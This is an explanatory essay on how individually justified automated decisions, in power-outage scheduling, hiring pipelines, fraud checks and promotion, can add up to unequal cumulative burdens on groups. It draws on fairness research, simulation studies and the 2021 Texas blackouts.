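# When Many Reasonable Automated Decisions Add Up to an Unequal Burden

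## What does it mean for reasonable decisions to add up to an unequal burden?

Distributional drift is a gradual change in how groups share burdens or benefits as decisions accumulate. The decisions may come from software that grants loans, removes posts, schedules repairs or cuts power, and each may have a sound reason. An auditor checks per-decision fairness by looking at one decision, or one round of decisions, on its own. Cumulative burden is the total of refusals, outages, penalties or other harms that a person or group has borne over a stated period.

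Suppose a city has five districts of 10,000 households each. On each of ten dry, windy days, the grid operator has to cut power to one district to keep a fallen line from starting a fire, as real utilities sometimes do. Software estimates what a cut would cost in each district, in lost trade and crew time, and picks the cheapest. The estimate is $100,000 for District A and $104,000, $106,000, $108,000 and $110,000 for the other four. These estimates are accurate and do not change from day to day, so District A loses power on all ten days and the other districts never do.

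Each decision was justified by the operator's standard, because any other cut would have cost more for the same safety. Sharing the cuts equally, at two days per district, would have raised the season's cost from $1,000,000 to $1,056,000. People might disagree about whether spreading the outages is worth an extra 5.6%, but nobody at the operator ever faced that choice. They made ten smaller decisions, and in each one, choosing the cheapest cut saved at least $4,000.

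Whether each round was fair between groups depends on who lives in district A. Suppose half the households in every district rent and half own. Each cut then reaches 5,000 of the city's 25,000 renting households and 5,000 of its 25,000 owning households, or 20% of each, so comparing renters with owners shows no disparity on any day. Suppose instead that 8,000 of district A's households rent and the other 17,000 renters live elsewhere in the city. Each cut then reaches 32% of renters and 8% of owners, a four-to-one disparity from the first day.

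With either mix of residents, 10,000 households lost power ten times and 40,000 never did. If renters live evenly across the city, renters and owners both average two outages per household over the season, and only a comparison of districts or households shows that the outages were concentrated. If renters cluster in district A, the ratio between the groups stays at four to one all season, but the gap grows from about a quarter of an outage per household to 2.4. Anyone tracking only the ratio would miss this growth. Ten outages may also do a household more than ten times the harm of one, if its savings run out along the way.

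*A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of the textbook on fair machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, re-examines a similar case from ride-hailing, which Cody Cook and colleagues measured in a 2018 study of Uber drivers. Cook's team, which included current and former Uber employees, found that women earned 7% less per active hour than men. The software that assigns trips ignores gender and experience, so a check of that step alone would have shown no unequal treatment. The researchers traced the gap to where drivers chose to work, how fast they drove, and how much experience they had. Men and women learned at the same rate per trip, but men stayed on the platform longer and drove more hours a week, so they gained experience faster.

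Cook and colleagues concluded that the pay gap did not come from discrimination. The textbook replies that all three causes could plausibly count as discrimination, which it can argue without disputing any of the study's numbers. It adds that the study never examined whether harassment by riders was driving women off the platform. It considers that omission especially serious because men's and women's participation differed by a factor of 2.7, a much larger difference than the 7% pay gap.

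### The basic fairness measures

The selection ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, Georgetown Law Technology Review, vol. 8) gives the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.74.

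The best-known convention for judging whether a ratio of 0.74 is low enough to worry about is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so 0.74 would draw attention. But the rule is only a rule of thumb. Raghavan and Kim explain that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification.

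Part of the trouble is sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.67. One hired 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, while the other hired 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. If the smaller firm had picked one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have pointed to bias against men. Even at the larger firm, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten, on a standard two-sample test. If ten such years are combined (300 of 1,000 men, 200 of 1,000 women), that probability falls below one in a million. The 1978 guidelines let agencies look at a longer period when they have too few cases. But pooling years only strengthens the evidence about the hiring practice, and does not measure how decisions have added up for any one applicant.

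The ratio can also be close to 1 even when one group is refused much more often than another. Suppose a lender approves 98% of one group and 95% of another. The selection ratio is 0.97, well above 0.8, but the lender turns down 2% of the first group and 5% of the second, so refusals are two and a half times as common in the second. Measuring who bears the burden of refusals therefore requires comparing refusal rates.

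The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. In a June 9 opinion, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the federal regulatory agenda projected final EEOC action in November 2026, effective January 2027. The ratio can still be calculated whether or not the threshold survives.

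Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. A lender that approves 60 of 100 applicants from group X and 60 of 100 from group Y satisfies it, whoever those applicants are.

Equal opportunity means that qualified people in every group receive favourable decisions at the same rate. If 80 of 100 applicants from X would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 from Y, a lender could approve 60 good payers from X, 30 from Y and no one else. Qualified applicants in both groups would then have a 75% chance of approval, so equal opportunity would hold. But the overall approval rates would be 60% and 30%, far from demographic parity. To approve 60 people from each group, the lender would have to accept at least 20 from Y who will not repay. It could meet both measures by approving 30 good payers and 30 non-payers from Y, but it would then be turning away ten good payers from Y while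 lending to non-payers from Y and none from X. The number of people who qualify may itself result from earlier refusals, and neither measure accounts for that.

A false positive is a case that a system wrongly flags, such as a permitted post that a filter removes as a violation. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags. If a filter removes 20 of 1,000 permitted posts by one group of users and 50 of 1,000 by another, the rates are 2% and 5%. Even if the rate were 2% for everyone, the burden could still be unequal, because a user who writes 500 permitted posts a year could expect ten wrongful removals and a user who writes 50 could expect one.

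All of these measures are calculated from a single batch of decisions, so they don't show whether the people refused today were also refused last month. A measure of cumulative burden has to add that information.

In machine learning, "drift" has a different established meaning. It usually refers to a change in input data, where the cases reaching a deployed model stop resembling the cases it was trained on. For instance, a credit model trained before a burst of inflation will start to receive incomes higher than any in its training data. Engineers watch for this because it tends to make predictions worse. In the invented city, the inputs are the same on all ten days and the cost estimates are right every time, so an alarm for data drift would not go off while district A's outages mounted. Conversely, if the cost of an outage doubled in every district overnight, the data would shift sharply,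 but an outage would still cost least in district A.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn named the general problem "the tyranny of small decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells. The train was the only reliable way into town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost too much revenue and stopped the service in May 1959, to the dismay of the same travellers. They had each been deciding about one trip at a time, but the railway had to make a single decision about the whole line. Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose x and the market responds with a large change X, it does not follow that the hundred would have voted for X.

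Kahn also proposed asking each resident what they would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. The closure was a market failure to the extent that the pledges exceed what people actually spent on fares.

In both Kahn's case and the grid operator's, each choice was made with only the short term in mind. The cases differ in two ways. Kahn was worried about a result that leaves nearly everyone worse off, whereas the outages suit four districts very well. The Ithaca travellers were also thousands of separate people who had no way to add up their choices. A single operator running a single program has the full record, so its failure to add up its decisions is harder to excuse.

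Thomas Schelling, another economist, added a division between groups, which Kahn's story lacks. In his model, from around 1970, members of two groups occupy squares on a grid, some of which are empty. Each person looks at the occupied squares among the eight around them and moves away if too few of those neighbours belong to their own group. If everyone is content with a third, someone with two similar neighbours out of eight moves. Any similar neighbours left behind then have one fewer neighbour from their own group, which may lead one of them to move too, and the newcomer changes the balance around the new square. After enough moves, the grid can end up divided into strongly segregated blocks, even though every person on it would have accepted being in the minority. The model leaves out segregation laws and every other outside pressure, so it cannot explain why any actual city is segregated,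 but it does show that a strongly unequal pattern can arise without a strong preference behind it.

The closest forerunner is a chapter in the US National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004). Researchers usually measure discrimination at one time and in one setting, such as a hiring decision or a landlord's reply to an enquiry. According to the chapter, such measures "may provide very limited information on the effect of dynamic, cumulative discrimination". Researchers might find small effects at hiring, evaluation and promotion and dismiss each as unimportant, even though together they produce a large difference over a career. The chapter also distinguishes effects that merely add up from feedback, where one incident makes the next more likely. For example, a teacher's low expectations can depress a pupil's performance, which then confirms the next teacher's expectations.

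This was more an argument about measurement than a finding. The National Research Council called its chapter "necessarily quite speculative" and said that very little research had tried to estimate cumulative effects. The evidence it collected was mixed. One study found that pay gaps between Black and white graduates were small at first hiring and widened in later years, which fits accumulation but has other possible explanations. Another found that the descendants of enslaved people in the United States had caught up in literacy with the descendants of free Black people within two generations of the Civil War. Disadvantage can therefore fade as well as build, so which of the two happens in a given system has to be measured.

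### Four routes to accumulation

A burden can build up through chained or repeated decisions. When a job applicant must pass a screening test, an interview and a background check, a slight disadvantage at each stage multiplies into a larger one by the end. Disadvantage can build up in much the same way when someone applies repeatedly to the same system. Regulators recognised part of this early. Under the EEOC guidelines, agencies first judge the total selection process for a job, and usually examine its components only if the total shows adverse impact. But this total covers the hiring process for one job, not the burden a person accumulates over many applications.

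Burdens can also accumulate because software ignores its past decisions. The invented grid operator is a pure case of this. Its software used only today's costs, so a 4% price difference decided the outcome on all ten days. Suppose the operator had added a notional $5,000 to a district's cost for each cut it had already had that season. District A would then have lost power three times, three other districts twice each and the last one once, and actual costs would have been $46,000 higher. This kind of accumulation can occur without any change in the residents or the data, which also makes it the easiest kind to undo.

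Decisions can also change the people or data that later decisions depend on, which is called a feedback loop. In a hypothetical from *A broader view of discrimination*, skill at chess happens to correlate with productivity among programmers. Once many employers hire on chess skill, good players get the programming jobs and the practice that comes with them, so the correlation persists because employers acted on it. In *Compounding Injustice*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Laufer (2019) found evidence in Philadelphia court records that incarceration itself raised the likelihood of later convictions, after controlling for existing risk factors. If that is right, a high risk score that leads to prison makes a later high score more likely. The statistics don't settle the moral question of whether a later decision-maker who relies on such a record wrongs the person again.

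The last way this can happen is through models shared across organisations. The same textbook chapter imagines a company that hires only people whose names begin with certain letters. The policy is absurd but fairly harmless while other companies are hiring, because rejected applicants can apply elsewhere. If every employer adopts it, some people cannot find work at all. Firms can cause this unintentionally when many of them buy the same screening tool or train different tools on the same data to predict the same thing. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on one underlying system. Each firm's records would show an ordinary rejection rate, and no firm would have a list of the people rejected by all of them.

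## How can every decision pass a fairness test while the total fails?

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, X and Y, apply to an employer with three hurdles: a screening test, an interview and a background check. At each hurdle, 50% of the remaining candidates from X pass, compared with 45% of those from Y. The selection ratio is 0.9 each time, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But 125 people from X pass all three hurdles and only about 91 from Y do, a ratio of 0.729, which is below the threshold.

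The ratios multiply because each stage removes a share of the people who remain. Two stages at 0.9 give 0.81, which passes, but three give 0.73, which fails, and ten would give 0.35. To keep the whole process at 0.8, each stage would need a ratio of about 0.93 with three stages and nearly 0.98 with ten. So an auditor who holds every stage to 0.8 allows more total disparity as the number of stages grows, probably without meaning to. The EEOC guidelines avoid this within a single job because agencies check the total first.

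The multiplication is exact, but using 0.9 at every hurdle is an assumption. If the early hurdles are unfairly hard on Y, the people from Y who clear them may be stronger on average than those from X, and would then pass a fair final interview at a higher rate.

The same employer seems to improve with each hurdle if the gap between the groups' survival rates is measured in percentage points. The gap is 5 points after the first hurdle, 4.75 after the second and 3.4 after the third.

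When a system checks the same people repeatedly, the gap between X and Y in the share wrongly flagged at least once can grow while the ratio falls. Suppose a benefits agency runs a monthly fraud check that wrongly flags 1% of innocent claimants in X and 2% in Y, and each month's errors are independent. The probability that an innocent claimant goes 36 months without being flagged is 0.99^36, or about 70%, in X and 0.98^36, or about 48%, in Y. By then the check has flagged about 30% of innocent claimants in X and 52% in Y at least once. The gap has grown from 1 percentage point to 21, while the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.7.

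| Months | X, flagged at least once | Y, flagged at least once | Gap in points | Ratio of flagged shares, Y to X | Ratio of never-flagged shares, Y to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| 36 | 30% | 52% | 21 | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| 69 | 50% | 75% | 25 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 240 | 91% | 99% | 8 | 1.1 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks in the sixth year and then closes, because the check eventually flags almost everybody. Someone who looked only at the gap after twenty years might conclude that the system had become fairer, although its error rates never changed. The last column treats a clean record as the favourable outcome. By that measure, the check easily passes the four-fifths rule in any single month, but the cumulative ratio drops below 0.8 in month 22.

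Unlike the share of people wrongly flagged at least once, the average number of wrongful flags per person has no ceiling. After 36 months, the average claimant has had 0.36 wrongful flags in X and 0.72 in Y. As with the power cuts, the ratio stays the same, at 2, while the gap keeps growing. The right measure depends on how the flags cause harm. If a single flag leaves a permanent mark on someone's file, the share of people with at least one is the better measure. If every flag takes a day of paperwork to resolve, the average is better. If a penalty starts only after several flags, the share of people penalized in Y can be well over twice the share in X.

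### Errors that even out and errors that do not

In the fraud example, chance alone determined which members of a group the check flagged. A system with the same error rate could instead keep making its mistakes about the same people, which would concentrate the burden on them.

Two systems could each make 100 decisions about every person and wrongly refuse 10% of qualified people in each round. One errs at random, so nearly everyone gets between 4 and 16 wrongful refusals. The other errs whenever a person has a certain lasting trait, such as a type of surname that its database always splits in two, and 10% of people have such a name. Those people are wrongly refused all 100 times, and everyone else never is. An auditor who samples any single round will find a 10% error rate in both systems.

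Most real systems will fall in between. Suppose each person has their own chance p of suffering an error in each round and that, given p, the rounds are independent. After n rounds, the variance of people's total errors is n times the average of p(1 − p), plus n² times the variance of p. The first term comes from luck, and the second comes from lasting differences between people. In standard deviations, the spread due to luck grows with the square root of n, while the spread due to lasting differences grows with n.

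Suppose half of a population faces an 8% error rate and the other half 12%. After ten decisions, the halves average 0.8 and 1.2 errors, but chance scatters individual totals by about 1, so the difference hardly shows. After 1,000 decisions, the averages are 80 and 120, and chance scatters the totals by only 9 or 10, so nearly everyone in the second half is worse off than nearly everyone in the first. Random errors even out only in proportion to the total. The absolute gap between lucky and unlucky people also keeps growing, but more slowly than the average number of errors.

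Early luck can also turn into a lasting difference. Laufer uses Pólya's urn, a standard mathematical model, to study repeated risk assessments in criminal courts. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and after each draw the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and depends mostly on the first few draws. If the feedback between prison and risk scores works like this, two defendants who start with the same prospects could end up with different ones, even if they don't differ in character.

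### When do fair parts make a fair whole?

Computer scientists have worked out when fairness guarantees for single decisions carry over to a sequence. In the workshop paper *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) studied two-stage hiring using a version of equal opportunity. Under their (1+ε)-equal opportunity, a qualified minority applicant's chance of a favourable decision must be at least (1+ε) times a qualified majority applicant's. If ε is zero, the minority applicant's chance must be at least as high. A positive ε requires it to be higher, which is meant to offset known bias.

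If the interview stage meets this standard with ε and the hiring stage meets it with δ, the whole process meets it with (1+ε)(1+δ). The selection ratios multiply as before, but here they cover only qualified people. In the paper's worked example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs, with the same proportion qualified in each group. Tripling the minority's relative chance at either the interview or the hiring stage raises the expected number of minority hires from 0.2 to 0.5. Tripling it at one stage and cutting it to a third at the other returns the number to 0.2.

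The product rule needs three assumptions. The first is that nobody gets the job without an interview, and the second is that the hiring stage is fair among qualified people who had one. The third, which is the troublesome one, is that the interview stage is fair among people who are qualified *for the job*. The people choosing interviewees may not be looking at that, since they may see only résumés.

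Bower and colleagues make the objection without numbers, but an invented example can illustrate it. Suppose 100 people in each group could do the job well. In the majority group, 90 of them have a good résumé. In the minority group, only 60 do, because fewer had anyone to show them how to write one. The employer interviews everyone with a good résumé and then hires every interviewee who can do the job. Each stage gives equal opportunity by its own definition of "qualified", yet the employer hires 90% of the capable majority applicants and 60% of the capable minority applicants.

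The rule would still hold if the résumé screen rejected the same share of capable people in both groups. An organisation that runs both stages can check this by testing whether its screen tracks the quality it eventually hires for. This is harder when different organisations run the stages. A later stage cannot always make up for the screen's unequal rejections, because an employer that has interviewed only one or two minority candidates cannot hire more than that.

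Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved more general results in *Fairness Under Composition*, mostly for individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances of a favourable decision. For each task, a metric assigns every pair of people a distance between 0 and 1, and their chances may differ by no more than that distance. Supplying the metric is a large part of the problem in practice.

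One of Dwork and Ilvento's theorems concerns people who apply to several places and mainly need one acceptance, as with college admissions or a home loan. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart, and every college gives one a 30% chance of an offer and the other a 20% chance. Each college is fair, because the 10-point gap is no larger than the distance between the students. If both apply to the same two colleges, which decide independently, their chances of at least one offer are 51% and 36%, a gap of 15 points. With four colleges the gap is 17 points. It falls below 10 again at nine colleges, because by then both students have probably got in somewhere. The fraud check's gap rose and fell for the same reason. Dwork and Ilvento note that the probabilities eventually converge, but students may apply to only five or ten colleges, where the gap can still be too wide.

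They also found a condition under which fairness carries over. If a set of colleges is already fair in this combined sense and gives every student at least an even chance of an offer, adding another fair college keeps the set fair, provided that the new college also gives every student at least an even chance. This works because a student's probability of being refused everywhere is the old probability of refusal times the new college's, and neither is above one half. If two students differ by at most d in each of these probabilities, each difference contributes at most half of d, so their probabilities of being refused everywhere differ by at most d. This guarantee is useful for lenders that approve most applicants, but not for employers or colleges that turn most people away.

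Another theorem covers systems that compete for the same person. Suppose a recruiter and a household-goods seller compete for a website's only advertising slot. Two visitors are equally qualified for the job, so the recruiter bids for each with probability 50%. The seller bids for one visitor with probability 80% and for the other with probability 20%, which is fair if their interest in household goods differs that much. If the seller wins whenever both bid, the first visitor sees the job advertisement 10% of the time and the second 40%. Dwork and Ilvento show that for any two tasks on which people differ, some pair of separately fair classifiers will be unfair in combination, whatever rule decides between them when both select the same person.

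Their remedy is to hold a lottery between the advertisers before either looks at the visitor, and let only the winner decide whether to bid. With even odds, each visitor in the example would see the job advertisement 25% of the time. The slot stays empty more often, however, because the losing advertiser cannot step in when the winner decides not to bid. In the example, the site would fill it 50% of the time instead of 75%.

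A lottery also helps when an employer considers candidates in order and stops once it has filled its places. People with friends at the company may hear of the opening first and get to the front of the queue. If the employer knows the full list of candidates, it can shuffle them before applying a fair test to each. If candidates arrive in an order that someone could manipulate, and the employer does not know how many there will be, Dwork and Ilvento prove that no method can guarantee fairness.

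Equal group averages can also hide unequal spreads. In one of the paper's examples, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of approval. In group A, half the people are certain of approval and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. After two attempts, 93.75% of B have at least one approval but only 87.5% of A do, so the share of people refused both times is twice as large in A. Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure as something of a technicality, since the second attempt brings everyone's chances of at least one approval closer together, and restoring parity would mean discarding real information about who in A is better qualified. Their reasoning is fair if the different chances within A reflect real qualifications, but if they reflect a lasting error about half the group, the results after two attempts show a problem that was not visible after the first.

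Forcing the total into balance can also go wrong. Suppose the household-goods seller bids heavily for new mothers, and the recruiter notices that too few women are seeing its advertisement, so it raises its bids for all women. The advertisement now reaches more of the women the seller wasn't bidding much for. The numbers for men and women match, but new mothers still rarely see the job. The recruiter may have no data on who is a parent and may not be allowed to collect any.

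### Small biases in a simulated company

The best-known demonstration that small biases add up is *Male-Female Differences*, a two-page paper from 1996 by the psychologists Martell, Lane and Emrich. They simulated a company with eight levels and a small bias against women in performance ratings. *simulator.py*, a public reimplementation, has 500 posts at the bottom level, then 350, 200, 150, 100, 75, 40 and 10 at the top. Men and women are equally common among recruits. Each employee gets a performance score from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the program slightly lowers women's scores. In each round a random 15% of staff leave, the highest scorers move up to fill the gaps, and new recruits enter at the bottom. The program stops when none of the original employees remain.

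*Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women faculty of colour, reports the result usually quoted from this kind of simulation, that a "1% downgrade" for women left the highest positions 65% male. That wording understates the bias. Martell, Lane and Emrich set gender to explain 1% of the variance in scores. With the re-implementation's numbers, that is a gap of about 2 points on an average of 50, or 4%.

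It is still a small gap. In the re-implementation, employees keep the same score for their whole career, so the error is entirely persistent. The ten top posts are 0.7% of the company's 1,425, and simply taking the highest 0.7% of scores from the two bell curves would give a group that is about 64% male. The many rounds of promotion therefore add little bias of their own. They mostly just select slowly from the far end of the curve, where a small shift in the average makes the largest relative difference.

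Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the simulation and found that the result takes decades of ordinary promotion cycles to appear. (With 15% of employees leaving each round, the last original employee leaves after about 45 to 50 rounds.) The result also requires a constant rating gap, the same spread of ratings for men and women, and random departures at a low, steady rate. The cumulative effect shrank when departures depended more strongly on good or poor performance, and it grew when fewer people left.

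Meldgin and colleagues also found that a difference in the spread of men's and women's ratings could often matter more than a difference in the average. They suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers might increase women's representation at the top more than programmes to reduce bias in ratings would. This is a reasonable inference from their model, which includes no data on how well either kind of programme works.

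Two of the original authors had already tested larger structures in *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007), which simulated companies with 757, 3,578 and 27,531 managers. Women did better in the smaller companies, where fewer competitions separated the bottom from the top. Even when gender explained 5% of the variation in ratings, biased ratings alone left the share of women at upper levels above the 17% that the researchers were trying to reproduce. When they added a division between line jobs, which run the main business, and staff jobs, which support it, women's share of chief executives fell to 5% in the large company and 10% in the small one.

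So different mixtures of causes can produce much the same distribution of men and women across job levels. Bullinaria (2018) makes this point about promotion simulations generally in *Agent-Based Models of Gender Inequalities in Career Progression*, and hopes to use them to find signals that distinguish the causes. A mostly male top level is consistent with biased ratings, but also with differences in ability or career preferences.

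*Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) offers one candidate for such a signal. In its version, employees work on projects that have a 50% chance of success, whatever the employee's gender, and promotion depends on the credit they build up. The researchers added six biases from earlier studies, such as less credit for women's successes and more blame for their failures. Gender explained about 2% of the variation in credit, so men gained on average 3% more from a success. Over 100 simulation runs, men came to dominate the upper levels. The biases that operated most often did the most damage. Withholding "stretch" assignments, which counted three times as much as an ordinary project, hurt women's chances at the very top but happened too rarely to affect every level.

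With the biases switched off, men and women at the same level had equally good records. When the biases were on, women who reached the top had clearly more successes than men at that level, because the women had needed more to earn the same credit. A real company could look for that pattern in its own files if it has a measure of success that doesn't come from the same biased evaluations.

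## Why do grid and city-service algorithms burden the same places repeatedly?

The software that kept cutting off District A is an example of memoryless optimisation, in which a program looks for the best decision using only today's data, with no record of who bore the burden before. On a real grid, the same place may remain the program's best choice to cut off for a long time, because features such as a village's position at the end of a long power line through dry forest don't change from week to week.

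Load shedding means deliberately cutting electricity to some customers to protect the grid or prevent a hazard. The usual aim is to shed as little as possible in total. *Fairly Extreme* (Sundar, Deka and Bent, 2023) points out that this can leave most of the burden on a small subset of customers. The total is the same whether a hundred towns lose one megawatt-hour each or one town loses a hundred, so nothing in the calculation favours spreading the cuts. The paper adds that grid operators routinely use some variant of this calculation to restore a damaged network, and even for safety shutoffs.

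### Keeping a tally of past outages

To prevent wildfires, a utility may switch off power lines that might start one. Several combinations of lines may reduce the fire risk by about the same amount while blacking out different communities, so the utility often has some choice. In *Sharing the Load*, Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) gave a program that chooses these shutoffs a record of its earlier cuts.

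Their program plans one day at a time. It takes forecasts of demand and of the fire risk along every line, then picks the lines to switch off by minimising

α × (share of demand cut) + (1 − α) × (share of fire risk remaining).

A larger α puts more weight on keeping customers supplied. The researchers set α between 0.3 and 0.6, with the lowest values on the most dangerous days.

The program then solves the problem again with fairness included. The new plan can switch off different lines, but it may leave at most 5% more fire risk than the original plan. It minimises

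β × (share of demand cut) + (1 − β) × (unfairness score),

where the score runs from 0 to 1 and the operator chooses β. At the end of the day, the program adds what each place actually lost to a running tally and moves on to the next day.

If x(m) is the electricity that a place lost on day m, its tally at the start of day j is

S(j) = x(j−1) + η·x(j−2) + η²·x(j−3) + … + η^(j−2)·x(1).

The forgetting factor, η, sets how quickly old outages stop counting. If η is 1, all outages in the season count equally, and if it is 0, only yesterday's count. Kody and colleagues used 0.9, which halves the weight of an outage in a little under a week. A place that lost 100 megawatt-hours on each of the first three days would start day four with a tally of 100 + 90 + 81 = 271. After seven more days without a cut, the tally would fall to about 130.

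The choice of η is partly ethical. Discounting old outages makes sense if households recover from them, but not if each outage uses up savings they will need for the next. The tally also counts lost electricity rather than people, so a large town that loses a tenth of its supply can have a higher tally than a village that loses everything, and would then get more protection.

One of the fairness rules, a weighted penalty, multiplies each new cut by the affected place's tally of earlier outages. Before scaling, cutting one more megawatt-hour from the place with a tally of 271 adds 271 to the penalty, while cutting one from a place with no earlier outages adds nothing.

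Kody and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated grid with 73 buses, which are points where lines, generators or customers connect. They placed it on a map of southern California and parts of Arizona and Nevada, and ran it with real demand patterns and fire forecasts for 13 to 22 June 2021.

| Rule | β | Demand cut over ten days | Fire risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | – | 13.7% | 92.8% |
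| Weighted penalty for repeat outages | 0.75 | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Smallest range between places | 0.25 | 43.7% | 92.5% |

The weighted penalty spread the outages more evenly and raised the total load shed by one percentage point. Sundar and colleagues measure the "price of fairness" as the relative increase in load shed, which here is about 7%. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the fairer plan could leave slightly more fire risk, which alone would have allowed smaller cuts.

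The range rule worked badly. It is meant to shrink the gap between the largest and smallest tallies on the grid. A program can do that by cutting less power from the worst-hit place or by cutting more from everyone else. Kody and colleagues suspect that theirs did the latter, blacking out places it could have supplied.

In a two-town example, each town needs 100 units, and fire risk forces a cut of 40 in one of them. Cutting only those 40 loses 20% of total demand and leaves a gap between the towns of 40 out of a possible 100. At β = 0.25, this plan scores 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.35. Cutting 40 from the other town as well doubles the demand lost but closes the gap, so the score falls to 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. Because the program minimises the score, it makes the second cut, which blacks out part of a town for no benefit to anyone. At β = 0.75, the scores are 0.25 and 0.30, so the program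 makes only the required cut.

The 43.7% is partly a result of the weight β, which was 0.25 for the range rule and 0.75 for the penalty. Kody and colleagues report that the range rule behaved more reasonably at higher values. But *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) finds the same fault in common equality measures, including the Gini and Jain indices. If one outcome gives two people benefits of 2 and 1 and another gives them 1 and 1, a pure equality measure ranks the second higher, although it makes one person worse off and nobody better off. The weighted penalty avoids this because an extra cut can never lower the penalty.

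The simulation has other limits. Its test grid has so many generators and routes that operators could switch off far more lines than they could on a real grid. The results also became erratic when the researchers gave more weight to fairness. They attribute much of this to planning one day at a time, because the program keeps a tally of past outages but has no forecast of which places the next day's wind will put at risk.

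In practice, according to Kody and colleagues, utilities typically switch off every line whose wildfire risk exceeds a set threshold, based on local conditions such as wind speed and dry vegetation. This rule doesn't account for earlier shutoffs, so if the same line crosses the threshold five times in a season, the customers who depend on it can lose power five times.

### Solar power that the grid turns away

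Households and businesses with solar panels can sell surplus electricity to the grid, but too much at once can push the voltage outside its safe range. Some network operators therefore publish export limits that change through the day. Any output above the limit that the owner cannot use or store goes to waste, which engineers call curtailment. Limits based only on the physics of the network tend to be tighter for producers at the far end of a line, where voltage is more sensitive.

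Limits that are fair in every hour can still be unfair over a whole day. Suppose the grid is congested only around midday, and the operator cuts every producer's output by 20% during those hours. A solar producer who generates all of the day's energy in those hours loses 20% of it. A producer with a wind turbine, who generates only a quarter of the day's energy in those hours, loses 5%. The solar producer loses four times as large a share, even though both producers faced the same percentage cut in every hour.

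*Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (Quessongo, Gebbran and Unsihuay-Vila, 2026) notes that batteries complicate this further, because energy stored in one hour affects what a producer can export in another. Its rule minimizes the largest share of available energy that any producer loses to curtailment over the whole day.

One simulation covered 24 hours on a standard 33-bus test network with 15 solar units, eight wind units and eight batteries. Under the cumulative rule, no producer lost more than 11.31% of its available energy that day, but total curtailment rose from 2.09 to 5.77 megawatt-hours, or from 3.5% to 9.7% of the energy the units could have generated.

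Most of that increase in curtailment probably came from a smaller total export allowance rather than from fairness itself. In the fair case, the researchers also cut the total allowance by 30% from 10:00 to 16:00, when solar output peaks. The fair limits added up to exactly this smaller allowance during those hours, and to the same total as the technical limits at other times. Isolating the effect of fairness would require using the same total allowance for both rules.

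The export limits were fair over the day as a whole, but they could be very unequal at a given hour. At 14:00, some producers had generous limits, while those at two of the buses could export almost nothing. Someone auditing only that hour might well have called the system unfair.

### What happened in Texas

Records of real outages are harder to interpret, and the decisions behind them were often less automated. In February 2021 a winter storm disabled power plants across Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the nonprofit company that runs the state's grid, ordered local utilities to cut demand. The utilities chose which circuits to switch off.

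*Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021) uses records from Austin's city-owned utility for the morning of 16 February. Across the city, 43% of customers had no power. In two East Austin postal areas that have historically been home to low-income Black and Latino residents, between 62% and 77% had none, compared with 8% in neighboring downtown. But some wealthy suburbs were also almost entirely dark, and Skibell and Lee found no statistically significant link between income and outages across the utility's whole territory.

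The utility said it had spared circuits serving hospitals, emergency call centres and other critical sites. One circuit can supply hundreds of customers, so people who shared one with a hospital kept their power too. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, told Skibell and Lee that circuits without critical sites tend to have more low-income residents. If she is right, a sensible priority rule will expose much the same neighbourhoods to outages in every emergency, as long as the wiring and the hospitals stay where they are.

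Statewide evidence points to race more than income. UMass Amherst reported on an analysis of night-time satellite images in which mainly white areas had an 11% chance of an outage and areas with a high minority share had a 47% chance. The team's later published version put the difference lower, at 1.5 to 3 times. *Disaster Response and Equity*, from the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, noted that neither income nor closeness to critical infrastructure was enough to explain the disparity, which suggests that Silverstein's account is incomplete. The satellite images also show only that an area went dark, not whether the power was cut deliberately or a line broke.

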